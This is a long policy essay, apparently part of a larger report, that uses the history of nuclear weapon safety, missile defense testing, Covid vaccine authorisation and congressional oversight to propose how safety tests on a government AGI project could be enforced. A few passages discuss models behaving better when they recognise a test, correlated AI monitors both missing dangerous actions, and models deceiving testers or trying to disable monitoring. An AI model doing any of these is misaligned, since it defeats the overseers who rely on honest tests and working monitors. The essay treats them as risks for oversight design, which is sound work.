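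A panel of physicists that reviewed these designs for Congress was confident that a single strong link would fail less than once in a thousand accidents. If two strong links fail independently, the chance that both fail in an accident is less than 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. But if the same fire can defeat both, multiplying the two chances is wrong. Weaver, a Sandia engineer, warns that independence is harder to achieve in more complicated designs.

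Stevens, who ran Sandia's nuclear safety department, didn't want his designers to rely on probabilities at all. He had seen contractors claim odds smaller than one in ten billion without data that could support them. He preferred to put the hardware on a table, state how it would behave in a fire, and invite skeptics to prove him wrong.

### The Army loosens the limit

In May 1972, the Army's safety committee reviewed Safeguard, a missile defense system whose interceptors carried nuclear warheads. It found that the Army's electrical equipment would not reliably prevent a nuclear detonation in an accident. Stevens recalls that people saw the finding as a clear threat to the schedule of a program then important to arms control talks with the Soviet Union.

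The project office presented its case to Walske that July, and one of its slides showed a limit looser than one in a million per accident. The briefer explained that Walske's figure still applied to the warhead and the looser figure covered the whole system, including the Army's equipment. Walske objected that he had meant his limit for the whole system. The safety committee's chairman then said that his committee used only qualitative standards and didn't recognize Walske's numbers.

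Walske ordered a special review. A Sandia analyst, Jack Hickman, found that one electrical fault could fire the launch circuits of the Sprint interceptor. The Army fixed this and some other faults. For those it couldn't fix in time, it adopted a rule that crews would not connect the warhead until they were about to lower the missile into its silo. The limit held even though this made operations harder, partly because the person who had set it was still in office and could say what he had meant.

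### The weapons already in service

Walske had written his limits for new weapons and set no date for older ones to comply. In 1973, Bob Peurifoy, who had just taken over weapon development at Sandia, reviewed the stockpile and concluded that the bombs and missiles carried by aircraft needed urgent work. Some of his colleagues opposed a refit, arguing that it would make Sandia look as though it had made mistakes and that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones.

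Peurifoy's boss, Glenn Fowler, sent their concerns to the Atomic Energy Commission in a letter on November 15, 1974. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985) includes the letter. Fowler explained that engineers had designed most of these weapons for long periods in storage, but that the military had kept many of them on alert since the early 1960s. He proposed retiring or refitting seven types of weapon and replacing four others over the next decade. According to Stevens, Sandia also wanted the military to keep these weapons on alert only for missions that were absolutely necessary.

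Officials responded by asking for detailed studies of each weapon, which Stevens regarded mostly as a way to delay. The government didn't start modifying older weapons until 1984. In September 1980, a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire on the ground in Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons.

Sandia worried most about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried on bombers that stood ready to take off. Its development began in 1967, before the limits were set, but it entered service in February 1972, nearly four years after them. The Washington Post reported on the problem in May 1990, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert the next month, more than 15 years after Fowler's letter.

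The physicists published their review in December 1990 as the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*. The panel, chaired by Sidney Drell of Stanford University, found that only 52 percent of the stockpile had the modern electrical safety system. It saw no technical reason for the delay. The government had given new weapons priority over fixing old ones.

Whether this was a bypass depends on the weapon. Most of the weapons on Fowler's list were older than the limits, which had never clearly applied to them. The SRAM-A is harder to excuse. If it counts as a bypass, it took longer to correct than any of the surveillance or interrogation programs after 2001. An AI limit that covered only new models would leave the same gap for models already running, unless it set a date by which they had to pass the test or shut down.

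No numerical limit covered the scattering of plutonium, which is less catastrophic than a nuclear explosion but more likely. In 1983, the government had to choose an explosive for the warhead of the Navy's Trident II missile. One available type was much less likely to go off in a crash or a fire, but it was heavier. Using it would have meant giving up perhaps 10 percent of the missile's range, one of its eight warheads, or some explosive power. The government chose the ordinary explosive, partly because officials thought the Navy's way of handling the missiles made an accident near the public unlikely. A limit might not have changed that decision, but officials would have had to show that the warhead met it.

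Some critics think weapon safety already gets too much money. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* estimates that upgrades buy several orders of magnitude less safety per dollar than other federal safety spending. This may be right if the chance of a nuclear detonation is tiny, but the accident record provides little evidence that it is.

### What 32 accidents can prove

The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* describes 32 accidents and states that none caused even a partial nuclear detonation. According to Reese, who compiled the summaries for a military course, only two of the accidents, at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland, spread nuclear material over a wide area.

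If every accident has the same chance *p* of causing a nuclear detonation, the chance of at least one detonation in 32 accidents is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>32</sup>.

| Assumed chance per accident | At least one detonation in 32 accidents | No detonation in 32 accidents |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | About 1 in 31,000 | 99.997% |
| One in a thousand | About 1 in 32 | 96.8% |

The second assumption makes a disaster about a thousand times more likely, but a clean record is almost equally probable under both, so we can't tell from the lack of a detonation which is closer to the truth. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has never happened in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its chance per trial is below about 3/*n*. After 32 accidents without a detonation, we can rule out only a chance above roughly 9 percent. Showing this way that the chance is below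 one in a million would take about three million accidents without a detonation.

The calculation is only an illustration. In many of the early accidents, the plane carried a weapon without its nuclear core, so no nuclear explosion was possible. Other accidents involved several complete weapons. Nearly all of them happened before Walske set his limits. Maggelet and Oskins (2014) point out in *How Many Broken Arrows?* that the Pentagon's count has also changed, from 17 accidents in 1968 to 27 by 1977 and 32 in 1980, and that it still omits four accidents during missile launches in the Pacific in 1962.

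The House Armed Services Committee panel concluded that, even with modern devices and tests, nobody could physically confirm odds of one in a million or one in a billion for every possible accident. It still thought the limits were useful as requirements for designers. When experts disagreed about a weapon's safety, the panel wanted the weapon's supporters to prove it safe, rather than rely on a lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

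### Interceptors before tests

Missile defense came under a federal law that normally requires a major weapon to go through operational testing before full-rate production. In these tests, ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions, and a Pentagon office that doesn't answer to the developers reports on the results.

On January 2, 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld created the Missile Defense Agency and exempted it from the Pentagon's usual procedures for setting requirements and buying weapons. On December 11, an interceptor missed its target because the part meant to hit the target failed to separate from the rocket. Six days later, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would begin operating a limited missile defense in 2004.

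The testing law stayed in force under the exemption, but it applied only when a program asked to move into full-rate production. A program outside the normal procedures could field interceptors without formally reaching that stage. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later explained that the exemption had in effect deferred several such laws. An AGI project could similarly avoid a test required "before deployment" by calling every release a research trial. A test triggered by the size of a training run wouldn't have this weakness.

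Crews lowered the first interceptor into its silo at Fort Greely, Alaska, in July 2004. Interceptors failed to launch in the next two flight tests, in December 2004 and February 2005. An interceptor of the type in the silos first hit a target in September 2006.

Rumsfeld and other defenders of the decision argued that a limited defense was better than none, because North Korea was developing long-range missiles and the United States had no way to stop even one. They also thought the military would learn faster with equipment in place and could improve the system gradually. The system had a possible use by the summer of 2006, when North Korea prepared to launch a long-range missile and the Pentagon reportedly put the interceptors on alert. The missile failed shortly after launch, so nobody learned whether the interceptors would have worked.

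From 1999 to the end of 2023, interceptors hit their targets in 12 of about 20 attempts, all planned in advance. The first test against a target with intercontinental range was in May 2017, almost 13 years after the first interceptor went into its silo.

The agency also raised its costs by starting to install interceptors with a new kill vehicle, the part that hits the target, before the vehicle had succeeded in a flight test. The vehicle then missed twice in 2010. In 2013, the GAO put the cost of demonstrating that it worked at about $1.2 billion, up from an original estimate of $236 million.

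Still, the case for early deployment was stronger for interceptors than it would be for AGI, because an untested AGI system might itself be the danger. An interceptor that misses mostly leaves the country as exposed as before, unless a president took a risk believing it would work.

The testing office is now weaker than it was in 2004. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 46 people, about half its earlier size, and the administration's 2026 proposal would cut its budget by two-thirds. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is working on Golden Dome, a much larger missile defense system that Trump said in 2025 should be operating before he leaves office in January 2029.

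### Two months of follow-up

Operation Warp Speed, which the Trump administration announced on May 15, 2020, had an even tighter schedule. It aimed to have Covid vaccines ready by January 2021, although vaccines usually took years to develop. But the FDA still had to authorize each vaccine before anyone could distribute it. In June, the agency published a numerical limit. A vaccine had to prevent at least 50 percent of cases in a trial, with statistical evidence that the true figure was above 30 percent.

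Most of the time saved came from taking financial risks and doing several jobs at once. Companies usually wait for trial results before building large production lines, because they lose most of the money if the vaccine fails. In 2020 the government paid several of them to start manufacturing during the trials. It also promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorized its vaccine. Companies overlapped stages of testing that normally follow one another, and FDA staff reviewed some data as it came in. Earlier research on related viruses helped, and so did the pandemic, since a trial finishes sooner when many people are catching the disease.

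The government agreed to pay up to $1.2 billion toward AstraZeneca's vaccine, but the FDA never authorized it, so some of the money bought nothing Americans could use. But the trials were large. The two leading ones both began on July 27, 2020, with about 43,000 people in Pfizer's and 30,000 in Moderna's.

In September, the FDA wanted to publish stricter conditions for emergency use authorization, the power the Pentagon had first used for its anthrax vaccine. Vaccine makers would have to follow at least half the people in a trial for two months or more after their last dose. The FDA chose two months partly because side effects of vaccines usually appear within about six weeks. Since the trials had started in late July and the vaccines needed two doses, the new conditions would make authorization before the November 3 election almost impossible.

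Trump said on September 23 that the White House might not approve the new conditions and called the plan political. The White House held up the guidance for about two weeks. On October 6, the FDA published the two-month condition anyway, in briefing papers for a public meeting of its outside advisers. The White House cleared the full guidance the same day. That evening, Trump complained on Twitter that the rules made it harder to get vaccines out before the election.

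Pfizer reported its first results on November 9 but didn't apply until November 20, after its trial had met the two-month condition. The final analysis counted 162 cases of Covid among people given a placebo and eight among those given the vaccine, an effectiveness of 95 percent. The advisers voted in favor on December 10, and the FDA authorized the vaccine the next day. The Washington Post reported that Trump's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, had told the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to authorize it that day or resign. Hahn disputed this account. By that day, though, the trial had met every published condition.

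The rule probably delayed Pfizer's application by at least eleven days, and perhaps a few weeks. More than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid by early December, so the delay did harm, though the first doses were too scarce to protect most people quickly. The FDA thought it was worth waiting because it planned to offer the vaccine to hundreds of millions of healthy people, many of them nervous about it.

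### Why the FDA's rule held

The two-month condition was only guidance, which ranks below a regulation and doesn't legally bind the FDA or the companies. The missile defense gate was a statute, but it never took effect, so legal rank can't explain the difference.

Vaccine makers had their own reasons to follow the guidance. On September 8, nine chief executives had promised not to seek authorization until large trials showed that their vaccines were safe and effective. They needed people to trust the vaccines, and FDA approval was the best way to earn that trust. A military AGI project wouldn't have to persuade the public to use its model, so it would have less to lose by skipping a test.

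The FDA's scientists also had influence. Peter Marks, the official responsible for vaccines, had said in August that he would resign if the administration insisted on authorizing one before the data showed that it worked. Like the threatened resignations at the Justice Department in 2004, his would have embarrassed the administration in an election year. The requirement was also simple enough for a reporter to check, since it specified two months, whereas the White House could have argued about what counted as "adequate safety data."

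A few weeks earlier, the FDA had authorized treating Covid patients with blood plasma from people who had recovered. It did so on August 23, the day before the Republican convention. It had no comparable published threshold for plasma, and the evidence came mostly from patients who weren't in a randomized trial. Hahn exaggerated the benefit at a press conference with Trump, then apologized. The comparison with vaccines is imperfect because plasma went to people who were already seriously ill, and criticism of the plasma decision may have made the FDA more determined about vaccines. But it suggests that officials find it easier to resist pressure when they have already published what they will require.

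Even a trial of 43,000 people can miss very rare harms. About half of Pfizer's volunteers received the vaccine, so by the same rule of thumb, a serious reaction that never appeared in the trial could still affect about one person in 7,000. In April 2021, federal health agencies recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six women among the nearly seven million recipients developed unusual blood clots. Doctors could stop giving the injections, but a project that found a dangerous flaw in an AI model would have a harder time stopping its use if someone had already copied it.

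### Putting a number on an AI system

The Washington Examiner opinion piece calling for an Operation Warp Speed for AI suggests that the government set benchmarks and tests for a system that could do ten years of AI research in one. These would mainly show whether the project was succeeding, and the piece doesn't propose an equivalent of the FDA. Without one, a project could copy Warp Speed's spending and parallel work but leave out the regulatory review that made people willing to take the vaccine.

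Congress couldn't simply apply Walske's limits to an AGI project either, because there is no agreed method yet for showing that the chance of an AI system causing a catastrophe is below one in a million, or even one in a thousand.

Engineers can't stage three million plane crashes, but they can give a model three million short tests. If it fails none, the rule of thumb puts its failure rate below one in a million, provided that the tests resemble real use. That condition would be hard to meet for an AGI system, which would do things that nobody had thought to test, perhaps over weeks rather than minutes. Unlike a bomb part in a furnace, the system might also behave better when it recognizes a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research reported that models sometimes noted in their reasoning that they were being tested, and that this affected how often they misbehaved.

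Adding layers of protection doesn't solve this problem as well as it did for Sandia. Suppose a project uses two AI monitors to watch a model, and each misses one dangerous action in a thousand. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss one in a million. But if the second monitor also misses half of the actions that the first one misses, perhaps because the company trained both on similar data, both will miss one in 2,000. A project that multiplied the two rates would underestimate the risk by a factor of 500.

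Sandia's engineers could also choose a capacitor that failed at a known temperature. AI researchers can't yet identify a part of a model that is certain to stop working before the model does something dangerous. They can build a weak link outside the model, such as a power supply that cuts out if someone disconnects the monitoring equipment, but this protects only against a model that is still confined to the building.

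For now, it seems better to base an AI test gate on things people can count. A law could require outside experts to try a fixed number of times to get the model's help with a biological weapon, and set a maximum number of successes. It could also require 30 days of supervised use on an isolated network before anyone connects the model to other systems. Neither would prove that the model was safe, and the testers would have to keep changing their questions so that the project couldn't train the model to pass. But an inspector could tell whether the project had done the tests.

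The law should also specify in advance what happens when the results are unclear, because unclear results will probably be common. Under the Drell panel's approach, the project would wait until its own staff could explain the result to the people who have to approve the run. The director would then have a reason to start testing early, as the vaccine makers did with manufacturing, rather than leave the tests until the week before the deadline.

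## Make sure someone outside the program knows

If an AGI project skipped a required safety test, people outside the project might not find out for years. Until they did, Congress couldn't withhold money over the breach, and no judge could stop the next training run. The Manhattan Project, the favorite comparison of people who want a crash program for AI, told Congress almost nothing.

### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

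In 1944, Congress gave the Manhattan Project $800 million through an innocuous clause, and only eight legislators knew what the money was for, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. A few others had a rough idea. War Secretary Henry Stimson's deputy, Robert Patterson (1945), told him in a memo that officials had mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in secret session. Patterson also wrote that the money came from budgets for the Army's engineers and for "expediting production".

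As a senator, Harry Truman ran a committee that looked for waste in war spending. When he asked about the project's costs, Stimson persuaded him to drop the inquiry, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Truman got his first full briefing in April 1945, after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president and less than three months before the first atomic test. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan did slightly better after he threatened in early 1945 to question the spending on the House floor. The War Department talked him out of it, but that May it let him and four colleagues tour the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. Officials had to offer Engel something because he sat on the committee that controlled the money.

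Officials wanted to keep the bomb secret from Germany and, increasingly, from the Soviet Union. The project produced more than 1,500 leak investigations (Aftergood, 2014). Its internal history, written in 1944, claimed that prompt action had kept any substantial information from spies. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) points out that the claim was wrong. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who both worked at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design. By the summer of 1945, Soviet intelligence knew far more about the bomb than almost any member of Congress did.

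### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

After the war, Congress gave itself much better access. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a joint committee with nine members from each chamber, and the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed" of everything it did. The committee could also write legislation, which joint committees normally can't. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* says the committee demanded information from the executive branch in a way that arguably has no equivalent today.

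But the committee often used this access to push for a bigger program. In October 1949, the commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and the joint committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to go ahead anyway. The committee did sometimes make reactors safer. It produced the 1957 law that forced the commission to publish its reactor safety advice. The same law limited the nuclear industry's liability for an accident to $560 million, because companies wouldn't build reactors without a limit.

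The rest of Congress knew much less. A file at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library on a 1970s bill records that many members felt poorly informed about the nuclear weapons program. The bill called for a yearly report from the joint committee. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, partly because it had become too close to the industry it oversaw.

The duty to inform Congress still applies, though the committee no longer exists. The U.S. Code's *Information and assistance to Congressional committees* (2020) requires the energy secretary to keep the responsible committees "fully and currently informed" of the department's activities. If the Energy Department ran an AGI project, members of Congress could cite this clause, but it is in the chapter on atomic energy, so the department's lawyers could argue that it doesn't cover AI. A new law that names the project could settle the matter.

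### Thirty years of copied telegrams

Congress was less curious about the intelligence agencies. In 1956, Senator Leverett Saltonstall, one of the few members who oversaw the CIA, told the Senate that the agency was willing to talk but that he was reluctant to ask, because there were things he would rather not know.

In December 1974, Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had been spying on Americans at home. The next month the Senate created an investigating committee under Frank Church of Idaho. Its staff learned that since 1945 American telegraph companies had been giving the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams without court orders. The staff also found that the CIA had opened more than 215,000 letters in New York over about 20 years. The government ended the telegram program in May 1975, less than four months after the Senate set up the committee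 and almost 30 years after the program began.

The Senate and then the House set up permanent intelligence committees, and a 1980 statute gave them the right to be "fully and currently informed". But the same statute lets the president limit advance notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight people: the leader of each party in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each committee.

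When only eight members of Congress are briefed on a program, they often can't do much about it. In July 2003, after a briefing on the STELLARWIND wiretaps, Senator Jay Rockefeller sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't evaluate the program without consulting staff. He put a copy in a safe. Eight members hearing about an AGI test would have the same difficulty. They could be told that a model "performed within expectations" and have no engineer to ask what the expectations were.

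### Iran-Contra

Congress can also control a secret program by refusing to pay for it. In October 1984 it passed the strictest version of the Boland Amendment, which barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from spending money to support the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government.

President Reagan's staff wanted to keep the contras fighting. Saudi Arabia gave them about $32 million, and Oliver North, a Marine officer on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), helped them get weapons and military advice. North also sent them nearly $4 million from secret sales of American missiles to Iran. The lawyer for a White House oversight board wrote a secret opinion that the amendment didn't apply to the NSC staff, because the NSC was not an intelligence agency.

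Members of Congress heard rumors and asked North about them. In August 1986, he told members of the House intelligence committee that he wasn't raising money for the contras or advising them on military matters, and the committee's chairman, Lee Hamilton, accepted this. Two months later, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of the supply planes and captured a crew member, and in November a Lebanese magazine revealed the missile sales. The bypass had lasted about two years, and the committee hadn't discovered it by asking the person responsible.

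Reagan had also signed an order in January 1986 telling the CIA not to inform Congress of the missile sales. The 1980 statute required a president who gave no advance notice to inform the committees "in a timely fashion". In December 1986, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that this wording left him almost unlimited discretion over when to tell them. An AGI statute should therefore set a deadline in days.

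Cheney, then the senior House Republican on the investigating committee, argued in a minority report that Congress had no right to restrict the president's foreign policy so tightly. Even some critics of the affair thought the Boland Amendment was badly drafted, since Congress had changed its policy on the contras several times. The courts never settled whether Congress could impose such restrictions. The public learned what had happened through the hearings, but the hearings also made it harder to punish anyone. North's convictions were overturned because his testimony to Congress, given under immunity, might have influenced witnesses at his trial.

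A spending ban on AI would be even easier to get around. The contras needed a foreign king's money, but a large AI company could pay for a training run that the government was barred from funding, then give the government the model. Congress would do better to prohibit the run, whoever pays for it or directs it.

### Secrets about harm

Information about danger can be secret for military reasons, or because it would embarrass the program. On the night of December 2, 1949, workers at the Hanford plutonium plant deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air. The Air Force wanted to practice detecting Soviet plutonium plants from a distance. Hanford normally let used reactor fuel cool for about three months before dissolving it. For this test, called the Green Run, workers waited only about 16 days and didn't use the usual scrubbers. Radioactive iodine loses half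 its radioactivity every eight days, so the shorter wait left roughly 600 times as much in the fuel.

The weather was worse than the planners had hoped, and the iodine settled over nearby towns and farms. Nobody warned families not to drink the local milk. They learned of the release in 1986, when the Energy Department gave in to public pressure and published thousands of pages of old documents. The documents also showed that ordinary production had released nearly 100 times as much iodine in the plant's first three years. A large federal study later found no link between people's estimated doses and thyroid disease, but the researchers had to reconstruct those doses about half a century after the releases.

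There was a real military reason to hide the Green Run, but the Atomic Energy Commission had less justification for hiding its research on people. Between 1945 and 1947, government-backed doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body handled it, mostly without consent. On April 17, 1947, a commission official, Colonel O. G. Haywood, instructed staff to classify as secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Less than two weeks later, the commission's general manager wrote the first of his letters requiring consent from patients, but the commission told outsiders about neither this requirement nor Haywood's instruction.

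The public learned the names of the plutonium patients in 1993 from Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the Albuquerque Tribune. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to settle claims over 12 people from the experiments. Most of the 12 had received plutonium, and only one was still alive by the time of the settlement.

Since the 1970s, presidents' orders have prohibited classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. But the official who classifies a document also decides what reason to give, so someone else needs to be able to read it. In an AGI project, a report that a model had deceived its testers might contain a few lines of sensitive technical detail, and an embarrassed manager could use those lines to justify classifying the whole report.

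### Watchdogs inside the executive branch

Some people in the executive branch have permission to read such documents and a legal route to Congress.

| Who | What they can see | What they can demand | Whom they tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | Their agency's records, though the defense secretary and CIA director can block some investigations if they tell Congress | Documents, with subpoenas for contractors | The agency head and Congress |
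| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified records on counterterrorism | Records and interviews from agencies; subpoenas for outsiders only through the attorney general | The president, Congress and, where secrecy allows, the public |
| Intelligence whistleblowers | Whatever their own job involves | Nothing | An inspector general, then the intelligence committees |

Inspectors general can't stop a training run, but they have done some of the best reviews of secret programs, including those of warrantless wiretapping and CIA interrogation. Congress gave the CIA an inspector general with statutory independence in 1989, after the agency's own inspector had failed to find out what happened in Iran-Contra.

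In January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, citing "changing priorities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. Eight sued, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department. Congress had tightened the law in 2022, after Trump dismissed inspectors general in his first term. A president must now give Congress 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons", as Law & Crime reported, and Trump had given neither.

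That September, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had obviously broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors. FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General* reported that if she did, Trump could fire them again after sending Congress a notice and a reason. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reported that she didn't consider 30 lost days of work irreparable harm. An AGI project could complete an entire training run in 30 days.

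The offices continued under new leaders. In December 2025, the Pentagon's acting inspector general reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department policy by sending details of a planned strike from his personal phone. An office with a permanent staff can evidently still investigate the head of its department after losing its inspector general, though its leaders now know how easily they could be dismissed.

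### The privacy board's missing members

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the September 11 attacks to check whether counterterrorism programs respect people's rights. In January 2014, seven months after Edward Snowden's leaks, a majority of the board concluded that the bulk collection of phone records had no legal basis. They found no case in which the collection had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Unlike a newspaper, the board could give lawmakers an account from people who had read the secret files.

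The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum (EPIC, 2025). On January 21, 2025, the White House told the board's Democratic members to resign within two days or lose their jobs. They refused, and Trump fired them, leaving one member. Two of the fired members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, a district judge ordered their reinstatement in May, reasoning that Congress had implied some protection by making the board independent. The D.C. Circuit suspended his order on July 1, because the statute doesn't clearly limit the president's power to remove members. It then waited for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

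The board's case was still unresolved after the Court ruled in June 2026. On November 13, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, James (2026) was still urging the judges to side with the fired members.

Three days earlier, the same court had upheld a different kind of protection. By law, the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, can be fired only if a separate advisory board agrees. The broadcaster's parent agency tried to fire the director, Michael Abramowitz, without asking the board. Pillard (2026), in *Abramowitz v. Lake*, wrote for the court that the attempt was illegal, that requiring the board's agreement is compatible with the president's constitutional powers, and that a judge could block the firing.

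Congress could similarly require a board's approval before anyone could fire an AGI project's inspector general. The president could probably fire the board members too, but replacing them would take time and attract attention. The Supreme Court might still treat an inspector general differently from the head of a broadcaster.

### A complaint that took six weeks

An engineer who sees a project skip a test may be the only person willing to report it. Under a 1998 law, employees of intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees.

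The best-known use of this law concerned Trump's request, in a July 2019 phone call, that Ukraine investigate Joe Biden. An intelligence officer filed a complaint on August 12, and the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found it credible and urgent. Under the law's timetable, Congress should have received it by September 2. But the Office of Legal Counsel advised that the call wasn't an intelligence activity and that the complaint therefore wasn't an "urgent concern". The acting director of national intelligence held the complaint back. Atkinson told the House committee on September 9 that a complaint existed, but not what it was about. After a public outcry, the committees received the complaint on September 25. Trump fired Atkinson the following April.

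Six weeks is very fast by the standards of the wiretapping and interrogation programs. The law worked mainly because Atkinson was willing to reveal that the complaint existed. An AGI law could let the whistleblower go straight to the committees' cleared staff, bypassing the agency head. It should also cover complaints about any breach of the safety rule, so that nobody could argue about whether training a model was an intelligence activity.

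Whistleblowers also need to keep their jobs. In October 2026, Judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's claim that civil service law takes away power that belongs to the president (Wagner 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). Civil service law protects intelligence officers less than other federal employees, but they have some rights. In July, a divided appeals court ruled that the CIA must allow appeals by officers it fired over their work on diversity programs (Law360, *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*).

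Most engineers on an AGI project would probably work for contractors, where civil service law doesn't apply. The law bars retaliation against whistleblowers who work for contractors on intelligence programs, but the executive branch mostly enforces that law itself. Anonymity could protect them better, yet in September 2025 Hegseth promised senior officers that the military would stop taking anonymous complaints.

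### The double black box

Even with full access to an AI project, these people might not understand it. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks argues that secrecy already made national security decisions hard for outsiders to see into, and that AI adds a second obstacle because it is often unclear why a system does what it does. Deeks teaches law at the University of Virginia and has worked as a White House lawyer.

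The two problems make each other worse. An agency lawyer may be unable to trace the data a contractor used to train a system, and so can't tell whether using the system is legal. If an AI weapon hits the wrong target, members of Congress may not know how much it did on its own, or even that it used AI, so they won't know the incident deserves an investigation. Deeks also thinks they may not want to know, because both parties see AI as the key to competing with China.

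Her main remedy is a statute for high-risk national security AI. It would require reports to Congress like those for covert action. It would also require notice of certain decisions, as the War Powers Resolution does when presidents send troops into hostilities. The statute would keep AI out of nuclear command and control and create a Joint Committee on AI. She also recommends an expert board with access to secrets, possibly modeled on the privacy board, and wants agencies to tell the public much more about why they use AI and how they test it.

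Faiza Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center for Justice, agrees with most of the diagnosis but doubts the reporting would work so easily (*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, 2025). A covert operation or troop deployment is a single event, while an AI system that helps run a battlefield may be on all the time. Congress would have to decide which of the system's thousands of outputs to hear about, and members and their staff might not understand the reports. Patel also thinks public explanations could turn into boilerplate. She doubts that technology companies will restrain the government, because they have lobbied hard for military AI.

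Patel's objection about continuous systems is weaker against an AGI safety rule, because training runs and safety tests each have a start date and a size, which makes them easy to report. The objection applies again once the project starts using the finished model, especially if the model helps build its successor. Reports could then cover specified incidents, such as an attempt to disable monitoring, as well as new runs.

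A small committee like the Joint Committee on AI could develop real expertise and keep secrets well, but its members might become the project's most loyal supporters, as McMahon did for the hydrogen bomb. Congress could make this less likely by limiting how long members serve on it and by sending the same safety reports to another committee that has no role in funding the project. The Congressional Research Service (2008) described related ideas for the intelligence agencies, including stronger inspectors general and more access for Congress's auditors. These measures would give members a second source of facts.

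The privacy board is no longer a very reassuring model for Deeks's expert board either. Even before anyone knew whether the privacy board's fired members would return, Patel pointed out that it would need a much larger mission and budget.

### The case for telling very few people

A rival that stole an advanced model could use it within days, so a project has good reasons to limit who knows its methods. Telling Congress also risks a leak. In January 1976, the House voted to keep a committee's report on the intelligence agencies secret, but the Village Voice published much of it the next month. An agency that expects leaks may also write less down, which would leave even cleared inspectors with fewer records to examine.

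But the people checking whether a program follows a safety rule need relatively little of what a thief would want. They need to know how large a training run is, which tests the model took, how it did and whether anyone granted an exception. They don't need the model itself or the code that trained it. Some detailed test results would be dangerous, such as an explanation of how a model had designed a pathogen, but those could stay in a secure room for a few technical staff to read. Restricting what Congress knows also doesn't protect a project from its own employees, as the Soviet spies at Los Alamos showed.

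Patel thinks agencies could also publish more than they say they can. Congress already requires the government to review important opinions of the secret surveillance court for release. The published versions have blacked-out passages, but they show how some programs work and whether the agencies obeyed the court.

Members of Congress who know about a secret program can act on what they know without telling anyone else. By law, the government can spend money on intelligence activities only if Congress has authorized the spending, and the committees set many of the limits in classified annexes. In 2004, the Senate intelligence committee reportedly voted to cancel a costly stealth satellite that few Americans had heard of. The program survived because other committees kept funding it, but the people debating it had the power to end it.

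Knowing about a problem isn't enough to stop it if most colleagues don't share the concern. In May 2011, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government was secretly interpreting the Patriot Act. He couldn't say that he meant the collection of phone records. It continued for four more years, and Congress ended it only after Snowden made the details public.

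An AGI law could give a worried minority more information and more time to act. It could withhold money for each large run until 14 days after the cleared staff of both parties had received the test results, so that they could question the engineers. They wouldn't have to approve the run, so one party couldn't block the project indefinitely. But any member who saw a failed test would have those two weeks to take it to the president or ask for a secret session of the full Senate.

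## Give someone the right to go to court

Congressional staff with security clearances who learned that a model had failed its safety test could question the engineers and warn the president, but they couldn't order anyone to stop. A judge could, if somebody brought a case in time. Opponents of American weapons programs have been asking judges to do this since the early 1970s, when new environmental laws gave them better grounds to sue.

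### Five megatons under Amchitka

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission was preparing to explode a five-megaton warhead deep under Amchitka, an island in Alaska's Aleutian chain. The test, called Cannikin, was for an interceptor in the Safeguard missile defense system. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), then less than two years old, required the commission to publish a statement of the test's likely effects. In July, eight environmental groups sued, arguing that the statement was inadequate.

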